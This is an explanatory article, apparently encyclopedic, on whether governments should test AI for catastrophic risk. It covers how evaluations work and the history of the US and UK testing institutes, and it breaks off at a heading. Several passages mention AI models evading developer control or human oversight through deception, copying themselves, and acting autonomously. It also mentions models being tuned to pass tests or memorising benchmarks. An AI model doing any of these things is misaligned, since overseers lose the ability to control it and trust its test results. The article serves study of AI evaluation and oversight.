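# Should governments test AI for catastrophic risk? The dispute over "x-risk evals"

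## What catastrophic-risk evaluations are and which governments run them

In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the American government's AI testing body had lost its way by running "x-risk evals" inside a standards agency. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. An "eval", or evaluation, is a test in which researchers give an AI model tasks and measure what it can do or tends to do. Since 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom have each had a public body that runs such tests on advanced models, often before the developer releases them. Much of the work concerns cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and whether it counts as testing for x-risk depends on how one defines "existential".

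### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure, whether or not it threatens humanity as a whole. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered from it.

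The distance between the two ideas is easiest to see where legislators have had to pick a number. California's SB 53, a state law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, is a good case; the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute. A catastrophic risk, for the purposes of that law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. (A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) The incident also has to involve the model doing one of the following:

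- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The 50-person threshold is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Both figures are far below the toll of human extinction, which would kill some eight billion people.

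Yet the list of causes overlaps with what people who fear extinction worry about. Its last item is a form of loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside what its developers or operators authorised, in ways they cannot readily stop. If a model escapes its developer's control and does $2 billion of damage, that is a catastrophe under Californian law. The same ability in a far more capable system is central to many accounts of how AI could permanently end human control. Evaluators can test for the ability without deciding which of these outcomes concerns them. They measure what a present model can do, because nobody can run an experiment whose outcome is extinction. "Catastrophic-risk evaluation", a test of whether a model could cause or help someone cause catastrophic harm, is therefore a more accurate name than "x-risk eval", which describes the worry behind some of these tests.

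### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, by what steps, and where the AI comes in. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, warned in comments to the American standards agency, NIST, that evaluators without a threat model risk measuring the wrong property. In comments from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) suggested that threat models should also separate the possible attackers: lone individuals, terrorist groups, criminal gangs, states, and AI agents acting on their own. This matters because a model that doesn't help a state's hackers may still help a novice a great deal.

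Suppose the evaluators are worried about a small criminal group that wants to shut down a water company's computers. They list what the group would have to do: find a way into the network, move from the first machine to more important ones, reach the systems that run the pumps, and avoid detection throughout. They then ask which of these things the group could not do today.

Evaluators cannot test the model on a real water company, so they build proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity. For a cyberattack, the proxy might be a simulated company network with planted weaknesses. Proxies in biology usually resemble the real activity less closely, such as practical work with harmless organisms or written questions about laboratory problems. A proxy can mislead, for example if the weaknesses in the practice network all come from exercises with published solutions, because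 a high score may then reflect the model's memory rather than its skill. Apollo Research's remedy is a varied set of tasks that have only the behaviour of interest in common.

Evaluators also need access to models without their full safeguards. Developers train public versions to refuse many requests for help with an attack, so a test of the public version would largely measure those refusals. Such a test is useful, but an attacker who gets around the refusals, or steals the model and removes them, gets the underlying capability. When the US testing body, then named CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings.

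Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model with one attempt and only a text prompt may fail at a break-in that it manages with a command line, web access and fifty attempts. Apollo Research recommends testing the whole system, including any tools it could realistically have when deployed. The exact wording of an instruction can also change the result by a surprising amount, so the company recommends repeating each experiment and averaging over several wordings.

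An average describes how a model usually behaves, but someone worried about an attack may care more about whether it can succeed at all. Apollo Research distinguishes benchmarking, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs over a range of inputs, from red-teaming, which is a deliberate search for a dangerous capability. Finding the capability shows that it exists, but not how often it would appear in ordinary use. If red-teamers find nothing, the model may lack the capability or the experiment may have been poor, and Apollo acknowledges that it is hard to know which.

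A score means little without something to compare it with. Say the model completes six of ten simulated break-ins. If a model already on public sale also completes six, the new one has changed little for the attackers. The more direct comparison is between people. Let one group of novices attempt the tasks with their usual tools and a similar group attempt them with the model as well. Uplift is the difference in how well they do:

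uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If the novices succeed one time in ten without the model and five times in ten with it, the uplift is 40 percentage points. SB 53 uses a roughly similar baseline. It does not count a risk as catastrophic if the risk comes only from information that the public could already find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

Finally, the evaluators report to whoever commissioned the test, normally the developer or a government. They may also publish their findings, but publishing some of them would help an attacker, and Apollo Research suggests discussing those with a government agency first. The recipient decides how to respond. A developer, for example, might strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to settle such responses in advance, with rules of the form "if the model can do this,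 we will not release it without that protection". They also wanted developers to estimate the risk itself, and give the example of a company that releases a model only if doing so raises the chance of a biological attack on American soil by no more than 0.1%. They compare this with nuclear power, where operators must keep the risk of a radiation leak below one in 100,000 per year, but acknowledge that methods for producing such estimates for AI are still being developed. Estimating the probability of a real attack from a result such as six break-ins out of ten takes many further assumptions about attackers, targets and defences.

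### Tests, standards, audits and licences

Disputes about AI testing often run together four activities that carry quite different powers.

A test measures what a model does. A standard is a published, agreed way of doing or measuring something, such as a procedure for running the simulated break-in so that two laboratories get comparable answers. Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a law or contract makes it binding. An audit checks whether a company did what the rules, or its own policy, required. A licence is permission that a company must hold before it may do something, and the issuing authority can refuse it.

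People use "auditing" and "evaluation" inconsistently. Apollo Research, for example, uses "auditing" for a broad set of practices that includes evaluations. The narrower sense is more useful here, as the earlier version of SB 53 shows. It would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that an industry of AI auditors had time to grow. An auditor could have found a company fully compliant even though its model was dangerous, if the protocol was lax enough. Testing the model could reveal the danger without showing whether the company was following its protocol.

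The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, compared AI testing to the work of America's road-safety agency. That agency's researchers crash cars carrying dummies into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards that manufacturers must follow. The American and British AI institutes also measure danger, but they cannot write binding rules.

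### NIST and the two institutes

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST specializes in metrology, the study of how to measure a quantity validly, repeatably and with known error. It also works with industry on voluntary standards and guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST has no power to regulate AI developers, so it cannot demand a model, fine a company or block a release.

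A company can show NIST's evaluators an unreleased model without giving it to a regulator that might later punish the company. This presumably makes cooperation easier, but an alarming result doesn't oblige anyone to act. NIST's standards are voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks, so NIST's choice of what to write about can affect what companies have to explain there. NIST has also announced an agreement for its institute to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing, where the government, as a buyer, can insist on terms that a standards agency cannot.

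The American government can stop a release when it wants to, but it does not do so through NIST, which is weak. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration blocked Anthropic, one of the leading developers, from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Both institutes date from November 2023 and both have changed their names since.

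| Institute | Name | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US institute | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | November 2023 to June 2025 |
| US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| US institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | since autumn 2026 |
| UK AISI | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 |
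| UK AISI | AI Security Institute | since February 2025 |

The US institute stayed inside NIST through these changes; its latest name follows an order by President Trump that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not list loss of control among the examples. UK AISI has publicly raised wider concerns. Its officials wrote, in a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham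 cited in November 2026, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

UK AISI has a larger budget than the American body but no more legal power over developers. It cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same complaint in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), noting that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

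Events that autumn bore them out. In September UK AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. According to reports the same month, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). British testing thus depends on the goodwill of the companies and, it seems, of the American government.

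Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up similar bodies. The sharpest dispute over what such a body is for has been in the United States, where the participants fall roughly into four camps. Some want governments to test for all forms of catastrophic risk, including loss of control, because they do not think developers should be the only judges of their own models. Kratsios and those who agree with him want NIST to return to standards and measurement science. Others would give priority to the discrimination, fraud and privacy violations that AI already causes. A fourth group would keep the tests for cyberattacks and weapons but defend them as a matter of national security, without the language of existential risk.

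## How the United States set up its testing institute and then renamed it, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden began the American testing programme on 30 October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. A president can issue such an order, or cancel a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order less than fifteen months later, but the institute that had grown out of it survived with a new name and partly different tasks.

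### Executive Order 14110

The order dealt with far more than catastrophe. Its opening lines, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), list fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition alongside dangers to national security. The provisions on testing were narrower. They turned on the idea of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

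- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last of these is a form of loss of control, so the subject was on the American agenda before the institute existed. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block users from the dangerous capability.

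Biden gave NIST 270 days to write two guides to generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content), one on managing risks and one on secure software development. In the same period, NIST had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples, and set out red-teaming procedures that developers could use on their own models. These provisions did not tell NIST to test companies' models itself. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had to build tools for evaluating models, covering nuclear, biological and chemical threats as well as critical infrastructure. NIST's part was fairly close to the standards role that Kratsios would later want for it.

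The order also relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of dual-use models report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could use to copy it) and how those weights were guarded, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST published its guidance, the results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software weaknesses, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself). These provisions required companies to disclose the tests they had run, but did not require them to run any.

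The Commerce Department could decide which models the duty covered. Until it did, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure that appears in California's SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at its theoretical maximum, could train a model at the general threshold in

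10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their maximum and would take longer. The amount of computing is only a rough stand-in for danger. But a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test for a dangerous capability until there is a model to test.

### The institute's founding and the letter from Congress

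The order's testing provisions did not mention an institute. The Commerce Department announced it two days after the order, on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were in Britain for the AI Safety Summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". This went further than the order, which had asked NIST mainly for guidance. The institute would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would give researchers environments in which to evaluate "emerging AI risks and address known impacts".

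A law firm's summary from the same day, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), adds algorithmic discrimination and privacy to the list. The institute's original mandate was therefore broad enough for both people who feared a catastrophe and people who cared more about present harms.

Raimondo expected to rely on outsiders, telling the summit that she would "almost certainly" be calling on many in the audience from universities and industry (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, Reuters). In mid-December, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about research grants that it planned to give outsiders in connection with the institute, complaining that the agency had not been transparent and had not announced a competition for the money.

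The letter did not name the organisations. Politico's report on it, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified one as RAND, a large think tank, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional at a major technology company. The letter's footnotes give this some support, since they cite a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership with NIST.

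The committee members objected to how NIST chose its partners and to the quality of the research it might draw on. These objections did not amount to opposing government testing of AI models. In February 2024, six representatives from both parties asked for an additional $10 million to establish the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

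### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The argument about outside influence then moved from grants to staff. In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a crucial post at the institute. Christiano is a computer scientist who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. VentureBeat described him as known for his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority.

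VentureBeat based its report on at least two anonymous sources who, it said, had direct knowledge of the situation. One of them alleged that managers had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. Raimondo herself reportedly chose him. Employees reportedly feared that his association with the two movements could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

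Critics of effective altruism, as VentureBeat summarised them, argue that its concern with existential risk takes attention away from risks that people can measure now, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. At a measurement agency, the more specific worry is presumably that someone who already believes AI may destroy humanity might choose tests that are likely to produce alarming results, or read ambiguous results as alarming. Such a person might equally take more care than others to measure the danger correctly. Outsiders can't tell which is more likely from the person's beliefs alone, and would have to look at how the tests are designed.

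Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the choice. He told VentureBeat that Biden's order called for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also wrote on social media that a quick appointment was worth celebrating because the order set tight deadlines. But he had a good deal of sympathy for the unhappy scientists. He said NIST had always done methodical and well-grounded measurement research, and a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was something new. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

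Kaushik was right that the agenda predated Christiano. The order included weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control months before anyone reported Christiano's name, so he could not have put them there. He could, however, influence how the institute turned these topics into tests, and the objection to him is strongest on that point.

Some readers doubted the report itself. VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to resign, or whether either of its two sources worked at NIST. The sources could have witnessed a wide revolt, or they could have been the only two people who were unhappy. Some sceptics inferred that neither worked at the agency, since the reporter would have mentioned it, but a reporter might also leave that out to protect them. VentureBeat had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment and had not yet received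 replies. The story is reasonable evidence that somebody close to the institute objected strongly, but weak evidence that NIST's scientists as a body did.

Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern". His official biography shows relevant testing experience, as he had started a project for independent evaluations of frontier models that later became part of METR, a non-profit evaluator. Before that, he had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The biography lists no work on biological or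 chemical weapons, so he would have needed other people's expertise in those areas.

Christiano, who had strong ties to the field of existential risk, was one of five people appointed, and he was given control over the design of tests. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, would bring in the views of civil society, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, would lead international work. Adam Russell, an anthropologist by training who had managed government research programmes, became chief vision officer, and Mara Campbell came from elsewhere in the Commerce Department to run operations. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the group would help establish "the measurement science" for safe and trustworthy AI.

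### Voluntary agreements and a presidential mandate

Raimondo published the institute's plans in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists tests of advanced models, guidelines and technical research among them. The department acknowledged that testing methods were underdeveloped and that frontier AI lacked standardised metrics, so the institute would have to develop its methods while testing models. Work on AI standards continued elsewhere in NIST. Slides on the agency's AI programme listed standards development and the Risk Management Framework separately from the institute, whose example efforts included evaluating highly capable models.

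The institute needed models to test, but no company had to provide them. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

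The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two large gaps in these agreements. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The companies also kept considerable influence over the agenda, since sharing a model remained their choice.

Biden set out the agenda in more detail on 24 October 2024, when the White House issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25. A memorandum of this kind is an instruction from the president to the agencies concerned with national security. This one made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing and divided the work as follows:

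- The institute would lead unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other risks as appropriate.
- The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- The Department of Energy, mainly through the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, had 120 days to seek the ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks. It would examine a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after further training to improve its performance.
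- The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to draw up a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological threats.

The work was probably divided this way because a realistic test of nuclear weapons knowledge needs secret questions and answers, and NIST is mainly a civilian science agency. Other agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information, so that one body could see most of the results.

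The memorandum also gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The tests would assess whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the building and deployment of other models with these abilities. A model that acts autonomously could cause harm without a person directing each step, and one that can build other dangerous models could spread the problem faster than people can respond.

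The memorandum also required the institute to publish guidance for developers, including on the misuse of models to harass or impersonate people, and to recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and coding. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. The institute also had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year and say how adequate its scientific methods were.

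The voluntary tests would also address present harms "as appropriate", covering privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and the safety of individuals. These harms were a lower priority, because the two-model target did not mention them. Kaushik, by then at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security". By the end of Biden's term, "national security" covered almost everything the institute tested for, from chemical weapons to AI systems acting on their own.

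### The change of administration

The 180 days ran out on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office. Trump had revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back as president. This ended the order's instruction to make developers report on their models. In a second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, Trump told his senior advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, including policies and regulations. The institute continued because revoking Biden's order did not undo the Commerce Department's decision to create it.

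The institute soon lacked permanent leadership. Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year to head the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards. In early February, Kelly announced that she was leaving the AI Safety Institute. She wrote in a farewell post that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill or subject expertise.

The same month, Vice President JD Vance went to Paris for the next summit in the series that had begun in Britain, now called the AI Action Summit. He called for less regulation of AI, and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration on responsible development. Britain did not sign either, and days later it gave its own institute its present name. Both governments therefore moved away from the word "safety", though they went on to use their institutes rather differently.

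On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's 3,400 employees, or roughly 15 per cent. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, explained in Fortune why this might be fatal to the institute. The cuts would fall on staff on probation, whatever they worked on. Probation usually lasts a year in American agencies, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on it. The reported plan also threatened the part of NIST that administered subsidies for semiconductor factories, so it is poor evidence that anyone had singled out catastrophic-risk testing.

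Supporters of the institute gave different reasons for keeping it. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to detect nuclear and biological risks from AI. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties, stressed the institute's role in coordinating work that the whole industry needed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". The new administration later used similar language to justify keeping the institute.

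Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had also praised NIST at his confirmation hearing, saying that it had some of the greatest scientists in the world and that they understood AI. He wanted to copy the agency's approach to cybersecurity, in which it publishes standards that other countries adopt, and he called this a "light-touch model". However large the cuts turned out to be, they did not close the institute, and less than four months later Lutnick announced his plans for it.

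### The renaming, task by task

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long operated under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. This is an odd description of the institute, which had no power to regulate anyone. The tasks listed below his remarks were much less of a break with the past. The table compares them with those in the founding announcement, the August 2024 agreements and the testing section of Biden's memorandum.

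| Task | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for testing and collaborative research |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, with access before and after release | Voluntary agreements; no mention of when access happens |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Lead unclassified tests | Lead unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
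| Autonomous AI systems | Test for "system autonomy" and autonomous malicious behaviour | Not on the list |
| Discrimination, privacy and civil rights | Address in voluntary tests, as appropriate | Not on the list |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Develop standards | Not on the list |
| Guidance and standards | Guidance on safety, security and trustworthiness; help with standards | Guidelines on security; help industry write voluntary standards |
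| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Compare American and rival systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Align work with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; seek American dominance of standards |
| Classified work | Coordinate with the agencies that lead it | Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
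| Place in government | Inside NIST | Inside NIST |

The renaming left testing for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons almost unchanged, so Lutnick's statement did little to stop tests for catastrophic risk. Evaluating models remained part of the institute's job and was not replaced by writing standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce used the word "evaluations" in four of the six tasks it gave the institute, and the work on rival countries' systems added to the testing.

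The largest omissions from the old agenda were discrimination and privacy, the main concerns of those who put present harms first, and autonomy, the item closest to loss of control and hence to existential risk. The omission of autonomy is less clear-cut, because the department introduced its examples of demonstrable risks with "such as", so the list was not exhaustive. An official who wanted to test whether a model evades oversight could argue that the risk is demonstrable if the model does so in an experiment. The department did want the institute to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems.

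Trump did not revoke Biden's memorandum when he revoked the order. He replaced it only in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which complained that the memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. For the first year after the renaming, a presidential instruction to test for autonomy was therefore still formally in force, although the institute's published list of tasks left it out. The published list is probably the better guide to the administration's priorities, because an instruction that officials do not intend to follow may have little effect.

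Observers disagreed about the change. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Carson's organisation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School republished in part, saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading fits the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, where the institute's tasks barely changed. Carvao's is more convincing for its other tasks, although the institute had little public accountability before the change, because its agreements with companies did not provide for publishing results.

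A president or a commerce secretary made each of these changes. Congress had questioned the grants and discussed the budget, but it had not written the institute's tasks into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California and one of the two who led the 2024 request for money, wanted it to do so. At a hearing in January 2026, he announced a bill to make the institute permanent, according to MeriTalk, another news site on government technology. He said the institute had kept "many of the same functions" across two administrations, and that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". He described its evaluations of models as essential to the agencies that regulate particular industries. Kratsios, who was testifying, supported the idea of a permanent institute but wanted it to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards.

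## The case for governments testing for catastrophic risk

Supporters of government testing give four main reasons. Companies have too little to lose from a catastrophe, and they are poor judges of their own products. Governments know secrets that companies don't, and may have to act fast in an emergency. These reasons support different kinds of testing body, and a good private one would satisfy some of them.

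### What a developer stands to lose

A company that releases a dangerous model does not pay for all the damage the model might do. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers this one the core policy problem of frontier AI. His example is a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon.

Some invented numbers show how this affects testing. Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer can lose at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt. The expected cost is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size:

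expected cost to society = 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

expected cost to the firm = 0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million

Suppose also that a $30 million test would reveal the danger and let the firm remove it. Society would be $70 million better off. But the firm would spend $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. If it cared only about profit, it would skip the test even if its managers had estimated the risk perfectly.

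Making the firm liable for all the damage would not change its answer. A court could award the victims $100 billion, but they could collect only $20 billion, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. If the possible harm were $10 billion, full liability would make the firm's expected cost equal to society's, and this argument would give a government little reason to step in. The argument therefore applies mainly to catastrophes that cost more than the company is worth. Trout (2024) gives the extreme case of an existential catastrophe, after which there would be few people, if any, to hold accountable.

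Competition widens the gap. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House official, points out in his Hyperdimensional blog essay *What Should Be Done* that developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. So a test that delays a release by several weeks can cost a developer far more than the researchers' wages.

Under the same assumptions, a test that caught the danger only half the time would still be worth $50 million to society, more than its price. If it caught the danger less than 30% of the time, it would not be worth its price to anyone. Whether present tests meet that 30% threshold is disputed.

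The gap between the two costs is a reason to intervene, but a government has options other than running tests. Weil prefers liability. Trout would have the government cover developers' uninsurable risks and charge each developer a fee based on how risky surveyed experts think it is. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt one could not pay, and a longer version in Lawfare predicts that they would then monitor each other. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, thinks that liability alone could backfire, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate dangers or disclose what it finds. He wants government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts to carry out checks in advance. Trout's fees and the joint liability would also work better if somebody measured how dangerous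 each model was, though a private organization could do that.

People can support government testing without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) dismisses existential risk as "speculative and distracting", but supports a permanent government tester because companies in a rush may neglect protections against weapons and cyberattacks. It cites as evidence a report by the security firm Enkrypt AI, which found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and dangerous chemical and biological content. Because a private firm discovered this, the example is better evidence for outside testing than for government testing.

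### Why developers should not be the only judges

In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak complained that the only people testing AI for safety were "the very organisations developing it". He did not want to rely on companies "marking their own homework". This complaint is different from the one about costs, because a company that stood to lose the full $100 billion could still fool itself about its own product.

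In December 2023 NIST asked for advice on its tasks under Biden's order, and two of the replies made this case in detail. Schuett and colleagues wrote that developers should not make decisions about training and releasing frontier models alone, because those decisions affect all of society. They argued that outsiders were needed both to discover what the models could do and to hold companies to account, since a company that expects scrutiny is more likely to test thoroughly and act on the results. They wanted tests of whether models could deceive and manipulate people, exploit software weaknesses, give instructions for biological weapons, or copy themselves and acquire resources, as well as tests for bias and threats to privacy.

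Apollo Research warned that under self-assessment, developers who know how the testers work may adjust a model until it passes, perhaps without realising it, and leave the underlying danger in place. Apollo therefore wanted red-teamers to be independent of the company and to keep their methods hidden from it. It compared self-assessment with the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes. Investigators found problems with how American regulators had in effect left much of the safety checking to the manufacturer.

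Models can also memorise a test that circulates widely. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* in October 2026, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argued that governments therefore need tests of their own that no model has seen. Scale built a 600-question chemistry test with the US institute and keeps the data private. Scale and Apollo both earn money from evaluations, so they have an interest in recommending more of them, but teachers who reuse exams face the same problem they describe.

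Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to issue guidance telling developers what to do, including how to arrange outside scrutiny. Apollo wanted standard definitions, minimum rules for reporting results, and accreditation for evaluators, like the checks on the bodies that approve medical devices in the European Union. It also suggested that NIST collect reports of harms and near misses, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines, because these would reveal which dangers the tests had missed. Neither group mainly asked NIST to test models itself. Most of what they proposed is work for a standards agency, and Kratsios could have accepted much of it. The case against self-assessment shows that someone outside the company should run tests, but it doesn't settle whether that should be NIST, another agency or a firm like Apollo.

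### What only governments know

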